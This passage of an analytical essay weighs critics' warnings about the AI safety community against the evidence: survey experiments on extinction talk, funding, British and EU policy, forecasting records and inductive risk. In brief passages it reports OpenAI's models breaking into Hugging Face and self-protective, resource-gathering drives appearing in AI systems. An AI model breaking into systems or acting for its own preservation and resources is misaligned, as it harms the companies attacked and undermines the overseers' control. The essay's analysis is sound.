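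| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | 3 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them (1–10) | 3 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood (1–10) | 2 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood (1–10) | 3 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact (1–10) | 2 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact (1–10) | 3 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and is adjusted here for the 69 hypotheses tested. By convention, a value below 0.05 counts as statistically significant. Six of the seven changes run against the distraction claim, but only one of those six is significant. The other change, a fall in perceived impact in Study 2, just misses the threshold. Study 3 did not reproduce that fall, and it deserves more weight because it had more participants and asked each of them about every outcome instead of one chosen at random.

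Hoes and Gilardi's title is a little stronger than their results. They found no consistent evidence of distraction, which is weaker than showing there is none. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says only that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present ones. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes further and says the common claim about distraction "simply is not true". Hoes and Gilardi's participants read five headlines in one sitting, so the study cannot show how years of news coverage affect people.

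Still, participants in every group, including the control group, thought AI more likely to cause present harms than catastrophe, so extinction had not taken over their concerns a year after the pause letter. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 respondents and concluded in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that extinction messages had not produced sustained mobilisation, and that people grew more concerned when they heard about jobs, relationships and mental health. These findings do not support the claim that talk of extinction distracts the public from present harms.

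### Budgets and policy agendas

Critics were often more worried about institutions than about individuals, and surveys cannot settle whether they were right. A reader can worry about two things at once, but a foundation has limited money and a legislature has limited time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also treats the experiments as evidence about individuals, leaving open the questions about funding, expertise and regulatory attention.

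Early signs do not suggest that funding for AI ethics collapsed. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased systems, about $110,000 a year under a 2021 grant and about $440,000 a year under one from August 2023. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms. But grants take months to arrange, so these may reflect earlier decisions, and the organisations might have received even more if nobody had been talking about extinction. The claim about funding cannot be scored because nobody knows what donors would otherwise have done. Money from Coefficient Giving, for example, counts as a loss to AI ethics only if some of it would have gone there, and much of it might have gone to pandemics or malaria instead.

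The evidence on policy is better. Cheung (2025), in *Generative AI, generating crisis*, found that Britain changed its approach to governing AI in response to a perceived crisis and the idea of a threat to humanity. The British safety institute's early neglect of bias partly fits this account. But the institute's later work on crime and security officially deals with present harms too. President Biden's 2023 order shows that a government could address extinction and civil rights together.

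AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* notes that Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated the warning of extinction, praised voluntary American rules in the same speech, and months later pushed to weaken much of the AI Act. The sequence suggests a link, but a politician who wanted European companies to compete had reason to weaken the act anyway. Bareis and colleagues are less convincing about America. They name the investor Marc Andreessen among the people who made existential risk central to policy, although he has spent heavily on defeating laws that address it. They also cite California's SB 1047, but the governor vetoed it.

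Talk of extinction may have influenced ministers more than voters. The critics' claim about its effect on policy is partly borne out. The British case supports the weak version, that such talk changed some governments' priorities. Evidence is lacking for the strong version, that it left people with less protection from present harms than they would otherwise have had.

### What the critics did not foresee

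If several large events are missing from the critics' texts, the theory behind those texts is probably incomplete, even though silence about an event is not a false prediction.

| Event | Closest earlier text | Foreseen? |
|---|---|---|
| Company staff petition for the means to slow AI, July 2026 | Metcalf and colleagues expected ethics staff to lose the ability to question company aims | No |
| OpenAI's models break into another company, July 2026 | None; the hype warnings suggested the opposite | No |
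| The US government acts against Anthropic, 2026 | Cremer and Kemp feared control by military and intelligence officials | Only in general terms |
| Voters reject data centres, November 2026 | Cremer and Kemp expected citizens to be more cautious than governments | Partly |

The petition had a precedent. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against a Pentagon contract, and the company let it lapse. Anyone writing about absorption after that knew that technology workers sometimes rebel, but none of the texts in the register predicted that safety staff would do so in large numbers, or that their chief executives would sign with them. Blue and Hogan did rate the chances of a moratorium as "slim to none" in 2024, and so far they have been right. Companies have paused some of their own work, but there has been no general halt.

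Whittaker, with her Cold War precedent, and Cremer and Kemp, with their warning about emergency powers, came closest to anticipating government coercion, but neither text describes a government punishing a company for setting safety conditions. Most critics treated company power as the problem and the state as too weak or too friendly to check it. Vertesi and colleagues still wrote in April 2026 that the people building AI "enjoy little regulatory oversight". By the time of the Montreal conference where they were due to present the paper, held from 25 to 28 June, government orders had kept Anthropic's two best models off the market for about two weeks.

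They also mention Anthropic's refusal to give up human control over weapons, and describe it as "apparently taking a more palatable stance" on safety. Image may have been one motive. But companies usually drop a gesture when it becomes expensive, and Anthropic kept to its conditions through months of litigation with the Pentagon. That is hard to explain with a theory that safety talk always serves the seller.

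### The safety community's own record

The break-in at Hugging Face resembled what safety writers had been describing since the 2000s, and it prompted one member of the community to ask how good the early predictions had been. He had a Claude model read four important texts from before 2015 and judge them against events up to summer 2026. The texts were Yudkowsky's 2006 paper on AI and global risk, Steve Omohundro's 2008 paper on "basic AI drives", Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and a 2013 conversation whose participants included Yudkowsky, Karnofsky and Dario Amodei.

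In the model's assessment, Yudkowsky and Bostrom were mostly right about the problem and mostly wrong about the technology. Omohundro had argued that AI systems would tend to protect themselves and gather resources even if their goals were very different. According to the same assessment, some of these drives have appeared, but in systems quite unlike those he expected. Yudkowsky was assessed as both the most mistaken and the most far-sighted participant in the 2013 conversation.

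This is weak evidence. The person who ran the exercise had not checked the assessments. He chose texts that the community already considered important, which leaves out forgotten ones that may have aged badly, and he did not decide in advance what would count as a hit. The model had information about how events turned out, and its training data probably included years of writing by the community's admirers. It also assessed a conversation in which the head of the company that made it took part. A fairer test would mix in critics' texts from the same years, remove the names, and have people from both sides agree on the claims before anyone scored them.

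Short-range numerical forecasts are harder to judge too generously. At the end of 2024, Ajeya Cotra and the forecaster Peter Wildeford each published predictions for AI in 2025, and both came close on most questions. Their main mistake was to greatly underestimate AI companies' revenue. Two good forecasters are not enough to show that the whole community forecasts well, but few critics of AI hype published forecasts that could be scored the same way.

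The AI safety community has been worse at predicting the effects of its own actions, since neither its careful founders nor its overhang argument has slowed progress as members hoped.

### Change at the speed of institutions

A third position has gained ground between the critics who dismissed the technology and the forecasters who expect it to remake the world quickly. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, known for exposing exaggerated claims about AI, set it out in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They use "normal" even for transformative technologies such as electricity and the internet, and they reject the picture of AI as a separate, superintelligent species.

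Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call advanced AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but think that people and organisations will set the pace at which society changes. In their example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials would still take years. Many critics stop there, whereas Kapoor and colleagues want to know how to make trials faster without making them less safe. They also want society to become more resilient, a defence they consider neglected in favour of alignment.

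Vertesi and colleagues had cited "normal technology" in support of the view that superintelligence is a distraction. Seven months later, Kapoor and colleagues put measuring progress towards AI that improves itself first on their research agenda. They take that possibility seriously but see a "growing chasm" between tasks with easily checked answers and open-ended tasks. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis belongs to the first kind, as do the well-specified tasks on which METR found Anthropic's models improving fast. When Kapoor and colleagues had frontier agents do open-ended research, expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected the resulting papers.

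Their position fits the evidence of 2026 better than the claim that AI was mostly hype. It is weaker where people can use AI without waiting for an institution. A hospital needs approval before it changes how it treats patients, but a criminal can use a hacking agent without approval, and an AI company can use a new model in its own research the day it finishes training. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their tests with newer models. If expert reviewers begin to accept the agents' papers, the main reason to expect AI research to stay at a human pace will be gone.

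## Which disagreements are about facts and which about values

Evidence may one day show how fast AI can improve itself, but not how much danger a company should be allowed to impose on other people in return for a benefit. Members of the AI safety community and their critics often argue about both questions at once.

An analytic gap is a mistake or omission that a group's own aims give it reason to correct, and evidence can close it. A value difference is a disagreement that would remain even if both sides agreed on all the facts.

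### Three questions

To sort a disagreement, one can ask:

1. **Would it survive agreement on the facts?** Suppose that both sides accept the same evidence and the same probabilities. If they would still disagree, at least part of the dispute is about values.
2. **Does the safety community have reason to correct the matter by its own aims?** If a mistake makes a catastrophe more likely, safety researchers should want to know about it, whatever they think of the critic's politics.
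3. **Has the community in fact conceded the point?** A concession is good evidence that the critics found a real gap. But one member cannot concede for everybody, and a group may refuse to admit a real mistake.

Critics and safety researchers share some aims. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned with catastrophic risks, and only 17% agreed that safety work slows progress and wastes time.

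Disagreements about AI may also be less about values than their tone suggests. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break down what guests on Lex Fridman's podcast had said about AI. They compared 7,526 pairs of arguments in which an optimist and a pessimist about extinction contradicted each other. Beliefs about cause and effect made up 40% of the underlying disagreements, forecasts 26%, present facts 19% and values 11%. For example, the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both treat extinction as unacceptable, but LeCun expects AI to improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up and Yampolskiy does not.

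The 11% figure for disagreements about values is probably too low for the disputes between safety researchers and STS critics, who disagree more about who should decide. The podcast's guests mostly argued about science and technology. They also left over 40% of their value premises unstated, so the models had to infer them. When the subject was AI companions, about a third of the disagreements were about values.

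### How much evidence is enough

Some disagreements remain about both facts and values because people have to act before they know the facts. Nobody can be certain that a scientific hypothesis is true, so anyone who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. Rudner argued that this decision depends on how bad a mistake would be (*The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, 1953). A scientist should want much better evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the chance of such a mistake inductive risk.

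Let p be the probability that a danger is real, D the harm from ignoring a real danger, and C the cost of precautions against a danger that does not exist. Precautions are then worthwhile if:

pD > (1 − p)C

which is the same as:

p > C / (C + D)

If acting on a false alarm is as bad as ignoring a real danger, precautions make sense only when the probability of danger is above 50%. If ignoring a real danger is 99 times as bad, any probability above 1% is enough. Two people who both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% can therefore disagree about whether there is "enough evidence" to act, and arguing further about the 10% will not resolve their disagreement.

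One objection is that scientists should just report the probability and let others decide what to do. Rudner answered that a scientist who reports a probability has already accepted a hypothesis about its value. This is not entirely convincing, since a scientist could report a wide range instead. Douglas (2000) answers the objection better in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* by arguing that scientists take inductive risks long before they have a probability to report.

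Douglas gives the example of a 1978 study in which toxicologists at Dow Chemical gave rats dioxin, an industrial pollutant. Pathologists later examined the same slides of rat livers twice more, and the tumour count differed each time. In 1990, at the paper industry's request, seven pathologists looked at the slides and had to settle their disagreements by majority vote. Calling every doubtful growth harmless makes dioxin look safer and may expose the public to more of it, while calling every doubtful growth malignant may burden industry with needless rules. Regulators who see only the totals cannot undo these choices. An AI evaluator faces much the same choice when deciding whether a model's false statement was a deception or an honest error.

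Douglas holds that values can affect how much evidence a scientist asks for, but that wanting a result is no reason to believe it. Similarly, fear of extinction can justify acting on a small probability, but it does not make the probability any larger.

Dioxin researchers could reduce both kinds of mistake by using more rats, although a two-year study of only 200 cost about $3 million. Getting more evidence is harder with AI because, as *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) points out, even indirect evidence about the danger typically requires someone to build powerful AI, which increases any danger there is. People who want more evidence before restricting AI are therefore accepting some risk to get it, while those who want restrictions now are accepting the risk of giving up benefits for nothing.

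Perfect hindsight would end most arguments about how much evidence to demand, but nobody has it when deciding. So in the question about agreement on the facts, "the facts" has to mean the evidence available at the time.

### Founding a safety-minded company

Suppose a founder and a critic agree on some forecasts (the figures are invented). Without the new company, the chance of a catastrophe is 10%. There is a 75% chance that the company's good example will lower that chance to 8%, and a 25% chance that the company will provoke its rivals and raise it to 14%. The average is 9.5%, so the company makes a catastrophe slightly less likely.

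A critic who accepts every figure can still object that the founder has no right to gamble with the lives of billions of people who never agreed to it. The founder can answer that staying out is also a gamble on other people's behalf, because less careful companies will build the technology anyway. No discovery about rivals would settle this part of the dispute, so it is a disagreement about values.

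If the chance of provoking rivals is 40% instead, the average rises to 10.4%, and a founder who wants to prevent a catastrophe should stay out. Underestimating that chance is an analytic gap because it is a mistake by the founder's own standards. Rivals did react to safety-minded companies after 2021, so founders had good reason to take this forecast seriously.

In the safety field's own literature, Navaie argues that a safety claim needs stronger evidence when the possible failures are more severe and harder to reverse. Navaie has AI systems in mind, but the claim that a new company will make AI safer is also a safety claim, and if it is wrong, the harm could be just as hard to reverse.

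Rudner wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had wanted to be that the first atomic bomb would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction. He also wondered why they had thought that probability was high enough, and whether they had ever considered the problem in these terms. One could ask the founders of AI companies the same questions, and their answers would at least separate how large they think the risk is from how much risk they are willing to accept.

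Some members of the safety community have conceded part of the factual point. Ngo has argued that alignment research sped up the development of chatbots. In *Safety isn't safety without a social model*, Critch (2024) told readers of the AI Alignment Forum that researchers would like to find a field that is certain to help, so they don't have to worry about corporate ethics or geopolitics, but that "no such field exists." Someone can admit that a forecast was wrong, though, and still think the founders were entitled to act on it.

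### A narrow remit for a safety institute

Soon after Britain set up the taskforce that became its safety institute, Science published the editorial *AI safety on whose terms?* (Lazar and Nelson, 2023). Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office, observed that companies were reportedly investing heavily in AI safety while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harm from existing products. They thought the prevailing technical agenda was inadequate and wrote that "only a sociotechnical approach" could truly limit the dangers. A sociotechnical approach studies an AI system together with the people, institutions and incentives around it. For example, someone who tests only the model will not learn that the company has laid off the staff who used to read the model's warnings.

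Lazar and Nelson claimed that only a sociotechnical approach can limit the dangers of AI. This is a claim about what works, so a safety researcher who does not share their politics still has reason to check it. Data & Society's *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach* adds that safety engineers have long used such approaches. "Only" is too strong, since the British institute's narrow cyber tests have been useful. But the institute has failed at its own job if a technical test misses a danger that studying the surrounding organisation would have caught.

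Some safety researchers have accepted this. *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* (Curtis, Iyer and colleagues, 2025) proposes extending safety work to the larger systems in which people use AI. Its co-authors include David Krueger and Victoria Krakovna of the Future of Life Institute, so the idea has support inside the community, though one research agenda is not enough to tell how widespread that support is.

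Even an institute that could detect every harm would have to decide which to work on first. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts which three of 24 risks most concerned them for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks, the most common choice, appeared on only 27% of the lists, followed by the centralisation of power on 24%. Overreliance on AI and its unsafe use ranked eighth for concern but twentieth for severity. The experts may have cared about something that the severity scale left out, or known less about risks outside their own fields. If the first explanation is right, people could agree on how severe each harm is and still disagree about which to work on first.

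Longtermists believe that a person's life matters equally whenever they live. If humanity survives, far more people may live in the future than are alive today, and they cannot vote or protest now. On this view, even a small reduction in the risk of extinction could do more good than almost anything else. A longtermist would therefore put loss of control over AI ahead of biased software, while still thinking that bias matters.

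In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Müller and Spielkamp agree that future people matter but reject this method of comparison. They argue that, under this method, even a 1% chance of affecting an almost infinite future population outweighs anything that happens only to people now. For them, dignity and basic rights do not add up this way, and benefits elsewhere cannot simply outweigh a violation of someone's rights. This disagreement is about values, so testing a model will not resolve it.

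People can fear extinction without being longtermists. If there is a 1% chance that AI will kill all 8 billion people now alive, the expected number of deaths is 80 million. Anyone who accepts that estimate has reason to worry for the sake of present people alone. Müller and Spielkamp object that such probabilities are personal judgements, not observed frequencies like those of coin tosses. They are right, but a government still has to decide how much to prepare, and ignoring the danger amounts to treating its probability as close to zero.

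Müller and Spielkamp also argue on factual grounds that human rights violations may weaken democracy, and that weakened democracies may be less able to cooperate against a threat to humanity. They say it would take empirical research to show whether longtermists systematically underrate such indirect dangers. If longtermists do, protecting rights now would also serve longtermist aims.

Whether leaving out bias is a mistake also depends on what "AI safety" means. Harding and Kirk-Giannini want the field to act on the broad definition, which covers all research on preventing harm from AI, and to judge each project on its merits. They want this because a field's boundaries affect whom governments consult. Their proposal would give bias researchers a hearing, but an institute could accept the broad definition and still give bias the lowest priority.

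### Should anyone build general AI?

Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres object to the goal of building AGI itself. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (Gebru and Torres, 2024), they use the acronym for seven movements popular in Silicon Valley, including transhumanism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They combine an engineering, a historical and a moral argument.

The engineering argument is that nobody can properly test a system without defined uses, so researchers should build AI for specific tasks. Navaie, who writes from within the safety field, accepts much of the premise, because people can give a general-purpose model an effectively unlimited range of inputs and no finite set of tests can fully establish that it is safe. But Navaie does not conclude that developers should give up general-purpose AI. Navaie compares the problem to medicine, where trials cannot cover every kind of patient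 but still make claims about treatments more reliable. How much remaining uncertainty to tolerate is again partly a question of inductive risk.

The historical argument is that the values behind AGI come from the Anglo-American eugenics movement, and that racism, sexism and other discriminatory attitudes remain widespread among the people building it. Evidence could show how common those attitudes are, but where an idea came from does not settle whether it is right. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan questions whether the TESCREAL label explains anything. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), which itself criticises how people talk about AGI, warns that sceptics, including Gebru and Torres, may treat their target as more uniform than it is.

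The moral argument is about what kind of future to want. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) compared statements by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the investor Marc Andreessen and DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded. MIRI puts survival first and holds that a better future depends on it. Andreessen wants growth and abundance. DAIR wants marginalised communities to help decide what technology is for, and to be able to refuse harmful systems even when engineers could build them.

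Oldenburg and Papyshev used only one text for each group, so they cannot show how many people hold these views. But the comparison suggests that groups with different values could still cooperate. MIRI and DAIR both want people to refuse to build some systems that are technically possible, so they could support the same restriction for different reasons.

### Public participation

The case for involving the public also has two parts. One is that participation leads to better decisions. At the Stanford workshop where Ahmed spoke in 2023, the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell supported this with the safety field's own argument that a system pursuing a measurable goal very effectively will tend to sacrifice whatever the goal leaves out. If a few similar people write the goal, they will probably leave out things that matter to everyone else, so researchers who fear badly specified goals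 have a reason to consult more widely.

A little evidence suggests that consultation helps. *Toward a More Expansive Perspective on AI Safety*, from Stanford's McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society, reports that Deep Ganguli of Anthropic described training a model on a "constitution", a set of written principles, that members of the public had helped write online. The model did modestly better on tests of bias than one trained on principles written by researchers. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI cautioned that nobody was sure how to interpret the results of such training. Consultation at that stage may also come too late to remove biases the model has already learned from its data.

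The other part of the case is that people are owed a say in decisions that affect them, whatever the outcome. Few people would abolish elections if a study found that experts chose better leaders. Hurlbut's objection to the Asilomar meeting was of this kind, so he could maintain it even if the scientists' rules turned out to be excellent.

If consultation made models slightly worse, someone who supported it only for its results would have reason to stop, while someone who thought it a right would want to continue. The safety community has reason to find out whether consultation works, and Anthropic's experiment shows some interest in doing so. But a company can ask people how a chatbot should behave without letting them decide whether it should build a more powerful one. The critics' democratic objection is mostly about that larger decision.

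### How far apart are safety and ethics researchers?

Some analytic gaps may persist because the people who could point them out work elsewhere. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (December 2025), Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller studied who had written papers together on safety or ethics. They used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 such papers from more than 100,000 conference papers, and left out authors with only one paper in the selection.

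The main result is that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field, with figures of 73.5% for safety researchers and 68.2% for ethics researchers. These three percentages are exactly consistent if the calculation covers only links between authors who worked purely on safety or purely on ethics. If those authors had chosen partners at random, about half of their links would have stayed within one field, so the separation is real.

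But the 83.1% seems to leave out the 51% of the 4,564 authors who had a mixed record. "Mixed" is also a loose category, because one ethics keyword in a safety researcher's papers could be enough to qualify. The fields are probably less separate than the 83.1% suggests, though how much less is hard to say.

The evidence that the two fields connect mainly through a few people is weaker. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers, but the figure was still 52.9% when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels at random, so much of this concentration comes from the general shape of the network. Only 16.9% of pairs from different fields could reach each other within five steps, compared with 21.5% with shuffled labels, which is a clearer sign of distance between the fields.

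Roytburg and Miller think the barriers are more social and institutional than intellectual. Co-authorship records cannot establish this, since people may also avoid each other because their values differ. But two of the complaints they describe are at least partly factual. Ethics researchers say that talk of extinction takes attention from present harms, but experiments with members of the public have not confirmed this. Engineers say that calls for justice are often too vague to build into a model. Roytburg and Miller suggest answering the engineers with shared tests, such as one that requires a model both to resist attempts to bypass its safeguards and to treat different groups fairly.

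### Two objections to the sorting

Values are open to argument even when evidence cannot settle them, though a company could try to escape criticism of its gamble by replying that it just has different values. Müller and Spielkamp, for example, criticise longtermism for implying that a tiny chance of extinction could outweigh any violation of rights, a consequence that many longtermists also find uncomfortable. People who spend billions of dollars acting on unusual views about the far future owe an explanation to those they put at risk, although they would owe none for merely holding the views. Separating disagreements about facts from disagreements about values can make that explanation harder to avoid, because a founder can no longer present a willingness to gamble as just a forecast.

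Another objection is that the term "analytic gap" can conceal the critic's own values, because the critic chooses which of the community's aims to use as the standard. This is a real weakness. Neglecting bias is a gap if the aim is to prevent all harm from AI, but it may only reflect a different ranking of harms if the aim is to prevent catastrophe. The British institute's early neglect of bias and discrimination was a gap by the aims of its own 2023 plan, which included them, but not by the remit that Peter Kyle gave it in 2025.

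Critics can reduce this problem by using aims that a group published before the dispute and by asking its members whether the description is fair. They cannot remove it, because critics face inductive risk too. They must judge, partly on the basis of values, whether it is worse to announce a gap on thin evidence, which may discredit useful work, or to wait for certainty, which may leave a dangerous mistake in place.

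### The warnings, sorted

Most of the warnings include a factual claim that the safety community has its own reasons to examine. Wang, for example, points out that rising tension with China may add to existential risk as much as reduce it, which should concern anyone who supports the race for the sake of safety. "Conceded" in the table means that some members of the community have said they accept the point or have changed what they do.

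| Warning | What evidence could settle | What values would still divide | Reason to correct it by the community's own aims? | Conceded? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry absorbs safety experts | Whether company interests change what experts study and say | How much independence to trade for access | Yes | In part, by staff who protested against limits on speech |
| Safety-minded people speed up the race between companies | How rivals react to new companies and methods | Who may gamble on others' behalf | Yes | In part |
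| They spread the idea of a race with China | Whether race talk makes haste or conflict more likely | How much risk to accept to stay ahead of an authoritarian state | Yes | In part; the community is divided |
| Safety institutes narrow public questions | Which harms their tests miss | How to rank present and future harms | Yes, for dangers within their remit | In part |
| Safety institutes depend on companies | Whether dependence weakens tests or findings | Very little | Yes | Yes, by the British government from the start |
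| Fear moves decisions to security agencies | Whether secrecy leads to worse decisions | How much public control to give up for security | Yes | Not clearly |
| The community stayed out of politics | Whether campaigning would have won better laws | Whether experts should campaign | Yes | Yes, by changing course |
| It had no public base | Whether wider support improves decisions and laws | Whether the public is owed a say | Yes | In part |
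| It misjudged its opponents | Whom it expected to oppose it | Very little | Yes | In part, by the sponsors of SB 53 |
| The feared abilities are far off or imaginary | What AI systems can do | Very little | No, the mistake was the critics' | Some critics have changed their views |
| Fear of AI serves as advertising | Whether it raises sales or investment | Whether people may profit from a true warning | Yes, if it feeds the race | Not clearly |
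| Talk of extinction distracts from present harms | Whether concern, money or laws shift | How to divide limited attention | Only if preventing present harms is also an aim | No |
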